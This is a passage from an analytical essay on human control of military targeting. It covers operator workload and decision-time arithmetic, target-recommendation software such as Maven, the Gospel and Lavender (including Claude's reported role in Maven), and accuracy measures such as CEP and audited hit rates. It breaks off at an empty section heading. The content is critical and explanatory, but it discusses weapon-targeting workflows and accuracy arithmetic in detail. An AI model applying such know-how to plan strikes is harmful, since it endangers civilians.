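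The most variable arrangement is **one operator supervising many drones**. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each drone reports a possible target once every five minutes on average and the operator needs 30 seconds to check a report. Ten drones then produce five minutes of checking every five minutes, which takes all of the operator's time. Delays occur even with fewer drones, because reports don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, standard queueing arithmetic gives an average wait before the operator starts checking a report of 15 seconds with five drones, 60 seconds with eight and 135 seconds with nine. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres in a minute, so some reports will be out of date before anyone looks at them.

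With twenty drones, the operator can spend 15 seconds on each report, or check half of them properly and leave the rest. If the drones need approval, they don't attack on the unchecked reports, and the commander loses much of the benefit of having so many drones. The commander may then be tempted to change the setting so that drones attack unless the operator objects, and the unchecked reports would then lead to attacks. That change would move the arrangement from Sharkey's level 3 to level 4 without requiring a new weapon.

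The operator's role also depends on the link to each drone. Loitering munitions, which circle over an area before diving on a target, usually operate with human approval. Bode cites reports that Ukrainian forces have used some that apply force without that approval in the final stage of flight. An operator could therefore be in the loop for one drone, on the loop for another, and out of contact with a third.

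### How much time a person has

A crew in the loop can make the decision only if the attack leaves it enough time. In an example with invented numbers, a ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometres away, flying towards the ship at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound. The crew must stop it before it comes within 5 kilometres. The missile covers those 20 kilometres in about 67 seconds.

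Not all of that time is available for a decision. The radar and its software need 10 seconds to establish a steady track, and the missile covers 3 kilometres in the meantime. The interceptor then needs 8 seconds to reach the meeting point 5 kilometres from the ship, so it has to leave the launcher when the missile is still 7.4 kilometres away. The decision must fall between 22 and 7.4 kilometres, which takes the missile about 49 seconds to cover. As a formula:

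time for a person = (detection distance − stopping distance) ÷ speed − tracking time − interceptor flight time

If four missiles arrive together and one operator considers them in turn, each gets about 12 seconds. Small changes to the assumptions can remove most of this time:

| Case (invented numbers) | Total time | Left for a person | Each, if four arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, detected at 25 km | 67 s | 49 s | 12 s |
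| 600 m/s, detected at 25 km | 33 s | 15 s | 4 s |
| 300 m/s, detected at 12 km | 23 s | 5 s | 1 s |
| 1,000 m/s, detected at 25 km | 20 s | 2 s | 0.5 s |

The 12-kilometre case may well arise with a missile flying just above the waves, because the ship's radar cannot detect it beyond the horizon. Doubling the missile's speed cuts the decision time by much more than half, because tracking and the interceptor's flight still take 18 seconds.

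A captain may have less than the 49 seconds to decide, because they would want time to fire again if the first interceptor misses. Allowing 5 seconds to notice the miss and 8 for the second interceptor's flight leaves at most 36 seconds for the first decision, including the time to read the display and reach for the controls.

The crew has the same 49 seconds whether it must approve the shot or can only veto it, but the consequences of running out of time differ. An operator who is too slow to approve a shot may lose the ship, while one who is too slow to veto a system that fires by default may let it shoot down a friendly aircraft or an airliner that the software has misread. In 12 seconds, an operator might check whether the object is sending a friendly identification signal and whether its speed and height fit a missile. Telephoning another unit to ask what it sees would probably take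 too long.

Under Sharkey's conditions for meaningful control, a commander or operator must be fully aware of the target area at the time of the attack, be able to notice changes, participate mentally, have enough time to deliberate, and have a means of stopping the attack quickly. An operator with 12 seconds to decide has a means of stopping the attack but meets few of the other conditions.

An essay in War on the Rocks concludes that keeping a human in the loop sometimes works less well than leaving the human out, and gives ship self-defence at superhuman speed as an example. That seems right for the last two rows of the table, but people still have judgements to make. A captain may have hours to decide whether to turn on automatic mode, and can consider whether airliners use the area, which direction an attack would come from, and how fast and low an object must fly before the system treats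 it as a threat. The captain makes these choices before anything appears on the radar, and they largely determine what the system will shoot at.

### Whether the loop is the right place to look

Several researchers argue that the three positions focus too much on the last few moments before an attack. Ekelhof, whose account of NATO targeting appeared earlier, holds that people negotiate and exercise control throughout the targeting process. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political body, sets the aims of an operation and approves broad sets of targets before the military cycle begins. Target selection happens in several phases, sometimes with no weapon involved. Ekelhof therefore wants the debate to shift from autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting.

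On this view, software that plays no part in firing a weapon can still weaken human control. It can also strengthen control by helping staff understand the situation better. Ekelhof treats both as possible. The long process does not guarantee good judgement, though, because a strike can pass through every phase with little thought in any of them. She quotes a US Air Force warning that staff absorbed in daily routine can slip into "blind target servicing", attacking one listed target after another without thinking about the purpose.

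In *Human–machine autonomies* (2016), Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber trace the concept of autonomy through early cybernetics and later robotics to widen the debate about automated weapons. They argue that the capacity to act belongs to the whole arrangement of people and machines. Hälterlein and Weber make the same claim in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, where they write that people and machines adjust to each other as they interact and produce agency "as a whole". If so, there may be no clear answer to whether the operator or the computer chose a target, because the operator sees what the display picks out, and the display shows what its designers expected operators to need.

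Bode calls this distributed agency and places it at many sites, including data preparation, long before anyone uses the system. A person who only comes in at the end may provide only the appearance of control. Software can search far more data than any staff could read, but its results may lack the context that people need to interpret behaviour. Bode also places practices along a spectrum, according to how much they leave to human judgement and how much to the machine. This resembles the graded scales, except that Bode grades what people and machines do together in a particular setting. Bode and Huelss (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms*, expect decisive parts of this distributed agency to be inaccessible to human reasoning.

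Suchman and Weber want to strengthen the case against automating weapons, and insist on human accountability for killing. But Ekelhof wants a better-informed debate, and leaves open whether a given technology would reduce human control.

The distributed view is persuasive as a description of how attacks come about. The Patriot modes alone involve the engineers who adapted Safeguard's logic, the officers who chose the mode, the trainers and the crew. But legal duties and command authority must rest with particular people, not with the arrangement as a whole. The legal duty to take precautions falls on those who plan or decide upon an attack, which can include a planner who set the search area as well as the officer who gave the final order, but each must have made a decision that others can identify. A crew also needs to know whose approval allows it to fire and who can withdraw that approval.

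Accountability is the best argument for keeping a human in some version of the loop. DiNapoli quotes the view that human-in-the-loop approaches help ensure "that an actual person is accountable". An investigator who finds that two hundred people and a database all contributed to a decision still has to establish whether any of those people broke a rule.

The named person need not be the last one to touch the controls. Wood argues that forces can use even off-the-loop systems while keeping clear lines of responsibility, provided that people set operational limits and targeting parameters beforehand. This argument fits the ship's captain well, who can know the area and the likely threats. It fits less well if the limits are loose or the surroundings later change.

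Naming only the last person in a chain of decisions can misplace the blame. After a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not stopped the engagement. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The board would have had more decisions to examine if it had a record of who chose automatic mode, who set the rules for classifying a threat and who judged the crew ready to supervise the system.

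## Software that proposes targets for people to approve

The Marine officer who prepared the 2016 strike on the Iraqi depot built the target file by hand. Decision support systems now do much of that work, and a person approves or rejects each target they propose. That person is in the loop, at level 2 or 3 of Sharkey's scale, but how much the person adds depends largely on what the software has done before proposing the target.

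### From sensor data to a proposed strike

The software first merges data from drones, satellites, radars and listening posts. Each source records in its own format, so the software converts the data to a common time standard and coordinate system and plots it on one map. An analyst can then see that a radio signal came from a field where a vehicle is parked.

Next, the software looks for candidates. To find objects, it uses a computer-vision model trained on labelled images. The model searches each new picture and draws a box around anything that resembles a class such as "truck" or "missile launcher". To find people, the software uses a different kind of model, which combines records of contacts, phones and addresses into a score for how likely someone is to belong to an armed group. Both models give each candidate a score, and people choose the cut-off above which a candidate goes on the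 list.

The software then ranks the candidates and may attach a strike option to each one that specifies which aircraft or missile battery could reach it, how soon, and with what munition. A reviewer sees the proposal with some of the evidence behind it, and approves it, rejects it or passes it to someone more senior.

The reviewer can reject a bad candidate but never sees those that fell below the software's cut-off. These omissions are less worrying for civilians, because the error that endangers them most directly is a civilian on the list, which the reviewer can still catch. But the software also determines which evidence comes with each candidate. If the only record that a building has become a clinic is in a database the software doesn't read, the reviewer gets a file that looks complete but omits this.

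### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in April 2017 with a memo from Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense. Its first problem was drone video, which US forces were collecting faster than analysts could watch it. The general overseeing the project said that analysts spent 80 percent of their time on mundane tasks, according to *Kill Chain*, a 2026 essay that is highly critical of Maven. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests by its employees. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over soon afterwards, as CSIS recounts in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

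People often use "Maven" to mean either Project Maven or the Maven Smart System. Project Maven is still the name of the wider programme, which includes the models that recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform, built on Palantir's software, where staff view those detections alongside other intelligence and plan strikes. CSIS cites a count of 179 data sources for the version that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, was using in 2024. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, in the Los Angeles Times, puts the number of inputs at more than 150. The platform reportedly had over 20,000 users by May 2025. In *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (August 2025), NATO's Joint Warfare Centre described training its staff on the alliance's own version.

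Most public knowledge of how people use the platform comes from demonstrations by the Pentagon and Palantir, which naturally show it working well. Yellow boxes mark possible targets on live video. In a demonstration quoted in Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, moves a detection into the targeting process with a few mouse clicks. The target then moves across a board with a column for each stage, like an office project board. The software ranks the available strike assets, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel before choosing one. Stanley said people used to do this work by moving detections between eight or nine separate systems.

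After the user chooses, the platform either sends the package to an officer for approval or moves it to execution, depending on who the user is, according to *Kill Chain*. Palantir representatives told Janes, a defence publisher, that parts of the company's software can be automated so far that a person approves a target and the system itself connects the sensor to the weapon (Rozouvan, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). With that much automation, the approval may be the last thing anyone does before the weapon fires. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet.

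The best-known measure of Maven's productivity comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. An assessment of the 2023–2024 exercises, quoted by CSIS, found that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff in the targeting cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That performance is easier to achieve in an exercise than in a war, where the enemy hides and the intelligence is worse. CSIS also says that Maven speeds up decisions without sacrificing rigour or judgement, but it gives figures only for speed and does not report how many targets either cell wrongly nominated.

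The Iran war was a much larger test of Maven. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One of those strikes destroyed a school in the town of Minab. People involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation of that strike told the Los Angeles Times how US forces had prepared for the attack on Iran. They said that in past conflicts staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, a task that includes assessing how each target serves the operation's objectives. This time, they said, Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes.

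These people spoke anonymously, and the Pentagon has not released their report. Their claim also covers only one stage of the process, and leaves out how long analysts had spent identifying each target beforehand and how long lawyers and commanders spent on it afterwards. The officials did say that the order for an overwhelming first blow had shortened the time for finalising targets, and that some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven.

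### What Claude did in Maven

Maven also includes a large language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text. The model has been Anthropic's Claude, which Palantir brought to classified networks under a partnership announced in November 2024. According to CSIS, the main additions are that analysts can ask the system questions in ordinary language and that the model can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections the vision models have already made. It can also help analysts develop possible courses of action.

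Accounts of Claude's role in Iran differ. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report, Lyngaas cites several sources familiar with US operations who say that tools like Claude sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. *Kill Chain* calls the attention to Claude a distraction. It argues that what matters is computer vision and the merging of sensor data, and that no language model in Maven detects targets or matches weapons to them.

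Both accounts could be largely right. Suppose an analyst asks which of 3,000 recorded sites matter most to the Iranian navy, and a language model reads the records and returns 40. The model has strongly influenced which sites a commander will consider, though it detected no new ones. None of these accounts identifies a particular Iranian target that Claude proposed, so Claude's influence on the strikes remains unknown.

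A language model's mistakes may also be harder to notice than a vision model's. If a vision model labels a school bus as a launcher, the analyst can check the image. If a language model's summary leaves out a doubt recorded in the original document, the analyst has to open that document to find it, and summaries are used partly to avoid that work.

Claude may not stay in Maven for long. Anthropic and the Pentagon have fallen out over limits on Claude's use, and Palantir says its software can run other companies' models.

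### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used at least two systems of this general kind in Gaza. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, lists buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender scores people. Much of the public evidence about how officers used them comes from the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, whose sources are anonymous.

Their first report, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, appeared in November 2023 and drew on conversations with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. The Gospel produced, among other things, automatic recommendations to attack private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad lived. The target file for each home stated how many civilians an attack was likely to kill. Commanders could then set a general limit, such as a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", which allowed officers to attack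 any target whose file predicted five civilian deaths or fewer. A former intelligence officer said a person reviewed the targets before each attack but did not need to spend much time on them.

The army had publicised how fast it produced targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that it used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 operation its AI-based system generated 100 new ones every day. This comparison probably overstates the software's effect. Kochavi was describing a targets division with hundreds of officers and soldiers, which the army had set up in 2019. The criteria for a target also changed. A security official told +972 Magazine that in earlier operations the army did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members for bombing. Once commanders allowed such attacks, far more houses qualified, regardless of the software.

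*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), which followed in April 2024, cites six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said that in the first weeks the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists and were not required to check thoroughly why it had marked someone, or to examine the raw intelligence.

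One of the six said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". This officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising the bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. At that rate, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check might reveal that the software had marked a woman by mistake, but it could not distinguish a fighter from a male civilian, even though officers knew that Lavender sometimes marked people with no connection to a militant group. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men, and the army bombed them after they entered their families' homes, usually at night.

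The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this account. In its response to the Guardian, it states that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It calls the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

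The first part of the denial is hard to reconcile with what an Israeli officer had said in public. Human Rights Watch (2024) found a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said the army had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The presentation makes it likely that the army had software to predict membership, but it does not show how carefully analysts checked the predictions.

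Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the two accounts partly agree but differ on what happened after the machine's initial analysis, which remains unresolved. Both could be accurate if the directives required an independent examination and officers skipped it during the most intense weeks. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

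Later reporting helps explain the hurry. The Israeli air force quickly went through a database of hundreds of extensively vetted militants and sites, and the military came under pressure to find thousands of new targets fast, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Common Dreams. The Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, reported that the army turned to the Gospel to refill its stock of targets, which let it continue the campaign without a break. The Washington Post also found that senior Israeli officers had debated whether the software's recommendations received enough scrutiny, according to The Jerusalem Post, so the concern about hasty review was not limited to the officers who spoke to +972.

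### Detecting an object and scoring a person

When a vision model puts a box around a vehicle, the analyst can check the model's work within seconds by looking at the same picture and judging whether it shows a truck. The analyst may still not know whose truck it is or what it carries.

A photograph cannot show whether a man belongs to an armed group, so a membership score summarises indirect evidence, which the analyst has to review to check the score. For Lavender, that evidence included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing phones and addresses, and appearing in Hamas files, according to accounts relayed by The Jerusalem Post. Frequent changes of phone and address are a poor sign of membership during a war. People who flee their homes change address and may lose or swap their phones, so the bombing itself could make civilians look more suspicious.

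According to Human Rights Watch, the tool in the 2023 presentation used "positive unlabeled learning". Engineers give the algorithm records of people the army already considers militants, which serve as positive examples. Everyone else is unlabelled, including both civilians and militants the army has not found. The algorithm identifies traits that distinguish the labelled people from the rest and gives high scores to unlabelled people who share those traits. It has no confirmed civilians to learn from. If the army was wrong about some of the original militants, the algorithm will also give high scores to people like them.

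The software gives each person a score, so someone must decide how high a score puts a person on the target list. Army officers reportedly set that threshold for Lavender. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people score above 90 out of 100 and 30,000 score above 80. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 would triple the list, even though the officers had learned nothing new about anyone on it. The law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify a percentage that officers could use to set the threshold.

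The Gospel lists structures, but a family home can only become a target because of who is thought to live there, so the system falls between those that detect objects and those that score people. The Jerusalem Post reports that estimates from several algorithms fed into the Gospel, which analysts could query. A reviewer might therefore confirm that the house exists and that its coordinates are correct without examining the resident's score on which the case for bombing it depends.

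### One target every 86 seconds

At a rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one target comes out of the process every 86 seconds on average. Each decision can take much longer than that if people work on many targets at once, just as a car factory may finish a car every minute even though each one takes a day to build. The average therefore doesn't support the conclusion of a War on the Rocks essay on AI and oversight, published after the opening of the Iran war, that this rate leaves roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision.

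The average time that people can spend on a target depends on how many of them there are and when they start:

time per target = number of reviewers × hours each works ÷ number of targets

| Arrangement for 1,000 targets (invented numbers) | Average time per target |
|---|---|
| One commander approves everything on the day, working 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 reviewers share the targets on the day, working 12 hours each | 14 minutes |
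| The same 20 reviewers start ten days earlier | 2.4 hours |

If three people have to look at every target, each has a third of the time in the last two rows.

At least part of the work for the first day of strikes in Iran was done earlier. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), US and Israeli officers had built the opening strikes on Iran's leaders into their joint war plan during extensive consultations, and changed only the timing at the last minute. The site in Minab had been recorded as a military compound for years. That case is also a reason not to be reassured by the table, because a target can stay in a database for years without anyone checking it again.

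Other evidence suggests less preparation. The investigating officials described a compressed period for finalising the list. Lyngaas reports that General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command before this war, has said the command built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours". If he meant dynamic targets in the doctrinal sense, staff could not have reviewed them days ahead, but he may have been using the word loosely. Kurilla is also hardly a neutral judge of what the 18th Airborne Corps's Maven exercises achieved, because he started them when he commanded the corps.

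Staff can make the final checks on a target only on the day of the attack. One commander could not have made them personally for 1,000 targets in a day. Either many people had the authority and the sensors to make them, or some targets received little or no fresh checking. The 86-second figure is not enough to determine which.

A goal from the Scarlet Dragon exercises is more informative because it refers to decisions. *Kill Chain* reports that by 2024 the Army's aim was 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people shared the work, each would make a decision every 72 seconds. Nobody has shown that the staff in the Iran war worked at this rate.

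### Does faster software leave more time for checking?

The best argument for such systems is that people were already leaving most of the data unreviewed. In Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through the images the company collects in a day. The unreviewed material could contain evidence that a site is civilian as easily as evidence that it is military.

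Software could also give people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If those figures are roughly right and software halved the gathering time, analysts would have about 17 times as long for analysis.

People would have more time to check each target only if commanders kept the same staff and the same number of targets. The Scarlet Dragon result is impressive because it suggests that about one percent of the people could produce the old output. In the year of the Iran war, the Pentagon was cutting staff who could help with checking, not adding them. It had cut the teams that work on preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one, according to the Los Angeles Times.

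A more promising idea is to have the software look for reasons not to strike. The essay in War on the Rocks proposes an AI "red team" that would continuously test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery, Military Times reports. After the Minab strike, Palantir added a similar function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies people may have missed. A person familiar with the function told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. Before the strike, some Central Command personnel had apparently assumed that Maven already did this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it.

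Critics worry about how starting from a shortlist affects a decision. In what the War on the Rocks essay calls the "triage trap", the software determines which options a commander ever sees. An officer given a nominated target, a matching missile and a button has to find a reason to say no, instead of having to work out from an open map what is going on in a place.

Merged data can make that harder by creating a false impression of agreement. *Kill Chain* describes how, in 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in the belief that it was a Yugoslav procurement office. Analysts had worked out the wrong location from outdated maps. Later reviews did not catch the mistake because each relied on the one before, and the file looked as well vetted as hundreds of others. No AI was involved, but a screen that draws on more than 150 inputs can show the same error several times,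 and an analyst may take the repetition for confirmation.

The other main objection is that volume becomes the goal. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, argue that armed forces confuse efficiency, or using less time and labour, with achieving the aims of the war. A member of the Israeli targets division told +972 Magazine, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Again, the pressure existed before the software. In the 1999 air campaign, NATO's commander demanded 2,000 targets, which made it easy to accept almost any link to the Yugoslav government as grounds for choosing a target.

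Slower review may have prevented mistakes in the past. *Kill Chain* cites a study of the 2003 air operations centre for Iraq, where British officers led some shifts and paused to reconsider the risks before approving attacks. Those shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The British also worked under tighter rules of engagement, so these results can't be attributed to the pauses alone.

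Militaries could settle part of this argument with their own records. Feldstein asked at the hearing how much data the Pentagon collects to verify the targets of its thousands of strikes. The same records could show how often reviewers reject a proposed target, how long they review each one before deciding, and whether either figure falls when commanders ask for more targets.

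## Precision, accuracy and reliability of guided weapons

After a commander approves a target, a weapon still has to hit it. Armed forces and manufacturers call many of their weapons "precision weapons", and the phrase runs together four claims:

- Repeated shots at one aim point land close together. This is precision in the strict sense.
- The shots land near the aim point, which is accuracy.
- The coordinates are correct, so the aim point lies on the object that the planners have in mind.
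- That object really is what the planners believe it to be.

Any of these can hold while the others fail. A launcher with a misaligned sensor may land ten rockets in a tight cluster forty metres from the target. The bombs that hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 landed where NATO had aimed them, but the aim point was on the wrong building. A crew can also bomb exactly the house that the planners chose, and investigators may later find that the family inside had no link to the enemy.

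Exact coordinates matter more for some types of guidance than for others. A laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of laser light that an aircraft or a soldier holds on the target. The crew does not need exact coordinates, but cloud or smoke may block the beam. A satellite-guided bomb steers towards stored coordinates, repeatedly checking its own position against them. It works through cloud, but it flies to the stored point whatever is there when it arrives.

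Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function under stated conditions. A guided bomb must separate from the aircraft, receive its guidance signal, steer and explode. A laser-guided bomb that works 95 times out of 100 over a clear test range may do much worse over a burning city, so a reliability figure means little without the conditions under which it was measured.

### Circular error probable

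Engineers usually express accuracy as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the shots land. A CEP of 5 metres means that half of the bombs land within 5 metres of the aim point. To estimate how far away the other half land, engineers also need a model of how the shots scatter.

The usual model assumes that a bomb's error along its flight path and its error to the side are independent, that both follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation σ, and that both average zero. The chance of landing within a distance r of the aim point is then 1 − e^(−r²/2σ²). Setting this to one half gives a CEP of about 1.18σ. Replacing σ with the CEP gives a simpler formula:

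chance of landing within r = 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²)

Half of the shots therefore land within one CEP, about 94 percent within two and 99.8 percent within three.

Real weapons depart from these assumptions in ways that matter to people near the target. Unguided bombs, for example, often scatter farther along the flight path than across it, so the pattern is an ellipse. A constant error is more serious. Suppose that bombs with a scatter of 5 metres (an invented figure, as are the others in this part) all drift the same way, so their cluster is centred 12 metres from the target. By the formula, 94 percent of them should land within 10 metres of the target, but only about a quarter would.

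The CEP also gives very little information about the worst misses. If five bombs in a hundred lose their guidance and land hundreds of metres away, those five are the main danger to a family living 300 metres from the target. But if the other 95 have a CEP of 5 metres, the CEP for all hundred is only about 5.2 metres, and testers who exclude malfunctions would still report 5 metres.

### From the approved target to a correct hit

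A strike succeeds only if every step works, so the probabilities multiply:

chance of a correct hit = identity right × coordinates right × weapon functions × weapon lands close enough

This assumes that the steps fail independently, but they may not, since smoke can disrupt both identification and guidance.

In an invented example, planners identify the object correctly 85 percent of the time, their coordinates are right 95 percent of the time, and the weapon functions 95 percent of the time. The weapon destroys whatever is within 10 metres of where it lands. The table shows the effect of reducing the CEP from 5 metres to 3, and the effect of improving identification instead.

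| Invented example | CEP 5 m, identity 85% | CEP 3 m, identity 85% | CEP 5 m, identity 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon lands within 10 m of the aim point | 93.8% | 99.95% | 93.8% |
| Hits on the right object | 72% | 77% | 76% |
| Hits on a wrongly identified object | 12.7% | 13.5% | 8.5% |
| Neither | 15% | 10% | 15% |

The weapon with the smaller CEP hits more of the objects planners aim at, including those they have misidentified. When 85 percent of identifications are correct, 15 percent of hits are on the wrong object at either CEP. Better identification produces almost as many correct hits as the smaller CEP does, and it reduces wrong hits by a third.

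Bombs counted in the "neither" row can still cause harm, because a bomb that misses its aim point lands somewhere else. A smaller CEP reduces that danger. But if a force reported only how often its weapons hit their aim points, it would report an improvement from 94 to nearly 100 percent in this example, and nobody could tell from that figure that hits on wrongly identified objects had also risen.

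### The Gulf War of 1991

The 43-day air campaign against Iraq in 1991 made guided bombs famous. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a review by Congress's audit agency, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), tested the claims that the Pentagon and manufacturers had made about them. The auditors used records that commanders had compiled to run the campaign. According to GAO, the Pentagon and the manufacturers had based their own assessments on the same records, so they and GAO disagreed over how to interpret them.

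The largest disagreement about hits concerned the F-117, a stealth aircraft that dropped laser-guided bombs. The Pentagon, the Air Force and the main contractor had reported that 80 percent of its bombs hit, but GAO put the rate between 41 and 60 percent. The auditors listed reported hits that lacked supporting evidence or conflicted with other data, including some that the aircraft's video did not support. They also listed failures that had kept crews from dropping their bombs, which a rate that counts only dropped bombs leaves out.

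The Pentagon initially reported a 98 percent success rate for the Tomahawk cruise missile, but that figure measured successful launches, not whether the missiles reached and hit their targets. GAO concluded that the figure did not accurately reflect the missile's effectiveness.

GAO also rejected the slogan of one bomb for one target. For each target they destroyed, coalition forces dropped an average of 11 tons of guided munitions, equal to about eleven 2,000-pound bombs, and 44 tons of unguided ones. The average for guided munitions ranged from 0.8 to 43.9 tons across target categories. These tonnages are a poor measure of accuracy, though, because a large installation needs bombs on many aim points, and commanders may attack again when they can't tell whether the last attack worked.

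Part of the shortfall arose because crews had trained to attack from low altitude but stopped doing so early in the campaign. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm Air War*, the unclassified summary that preceded the full report, explains that attacks from medium and high altitude put sensors at distances that were not ideal for identifying or hitting targets. Cloud, smoke and even humidity interfered with infrared and laser systems. Some pilots told GAO that they sometimes could not distinguish a tank from a truck or tell whether it had already been destroyed.

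Pentagon official Frederick Frostic called GAO's analysis simplistic because the more complex weapons had faced the toughest defences and so could not be compared with older ones, The Spokesman-Review reported. This is a good objection to GAO's ranking of expensive aircraft against cheap ones. It does little to support the 80 percent figure, which is a claim about how many F-117 bombs hit, however strong the defences were. GAO considered a hit rate of 41 to 60 percent highly effective, and thought that the performance of some advanced systems may have been unprecedented in combat.

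### Coalition strikes in Iraq

The 1991 dispute was mostly about whether bombs hit their targets. A quarter of a century later, the US-led coalition against the Islamic State made a broader claim when a US Central Command spokesman called its operations "one of the most precise air campaigns in military history", as quoted in *The Uncounted*, a New York Times Magazine investigation (Khan and Gopal, 2017). By the coalition's own data, 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157, according to Democracy Now! (2017).

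Khan and Gopal spent 18 months checking this on the ground. Between April 2016 and June 2017 they visited the sites of nearly 150 strikes in northern Iraq, soon after the Islamic State lost the territory. They interviewed hundreds of witnesses, survivors, officials and informants, photographed bomb fragments, looked for Islamic State targets nearby and compared their findings with satellite images. In three areas they recorded every airstrike they could identify, 103 in all, and gave coalition analysts the coordinates and date ranges to compare with the military's records.

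One in five of the coalition strikes that investigators identified had killed civilians, about 31 times the official rate, according to an extract in Transform Defence's *The human tragedies of 'precision' bombings* (2018). The rate stayed at about one in five whichever distance threshold the investigators used to include strikes. With a threshold of 600 metres, the sample contained 65 strikes, 15 of which had killed at least 54 people in total.

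The sample is small, at 65 strikes. If it were random, the 95 percent margin of error would put the true rate between 15 and 35 percent. Even the low end is more than 20 times the official figure, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The choice of places is a more serious limitation. Khan and Gopal surveyed three areas that the Islamic State had held, where civilians lived close to the fighting, while the official total also covers strikes elsewhere in Iraq. Multiplying their rate by 14,000 would therefore not give a reliable estimate of how many strikes killed civilians, but the rate is still strong evidence that the coalition's count missed a great many deaths.

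Their results also suggest where the targeting process failed. Some of the dead had been near a legitimate target, but the authors judged that many others died because the coalition, relying on flawed or outdated intelligence, had mistaken civilians for fighters. The coalition published a video of one strike near Mosul and described it as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. The video showed direct hits on the homes of two brothers, Basim and Mohannad Razzo, and the strike killed four members of the family. Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) reports that three weeks after the article appeared, officials had admitted their mistake about the Razzo family, but the coalition had still not responded publicly to the investigation as a whole.

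Khan later obtained about 1,300 of the military's own assessments of alleged civilian casualties. According to Utrecht University's summary of her work, she used these and further visits to attribute the failures mostly to flawed intelligence, confirmation bias and misidentified targets. A smaller CEP would not by itself address any of these causes.

### Hit rates for drones that fly the last stretch alone

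Drones that can lock on to a vehicle and finish the attack without a radio link, such as those used in Ukraine, should hit more often, but the hit rate depends heavily on which drones are counted.

In a hypothetical example, a unit launches 100 drones. Half never lock on to a vehicle because of jamming, crashes or empty roads. Pilots lock the other 50 on to vehicles, and 20 of those would hit without last-stretch guidance, compared with 40 with it. The manufacturer can truthfully claim that guidance raised the hit rate from 40 to 80 percent, but as a share of all the drones the unit launched, hits rose from 20 to 40 percent. If a fifth of the vehicles hit were wrecks, decoys or civilian cars, the share of launched drones that hit a real military target rose from 16 to 32 percent, and hits on wrong targets doubled from four to eight.

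All of these rates describe the same hundred flights. Anyone comparing claims about such drones needs to know who did the counting, whether they started at launch or at lock-on, and how they confirmed a hit. The drone's own camera is destroyed on impact, so a second drone usually has to film the result. Developers have an interest in starting at lock-on, which is also the fairest way to judge the tracking software by itself. A commander deciding how many drones to send needs the rate from launch.

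### Somalia before and after Maven

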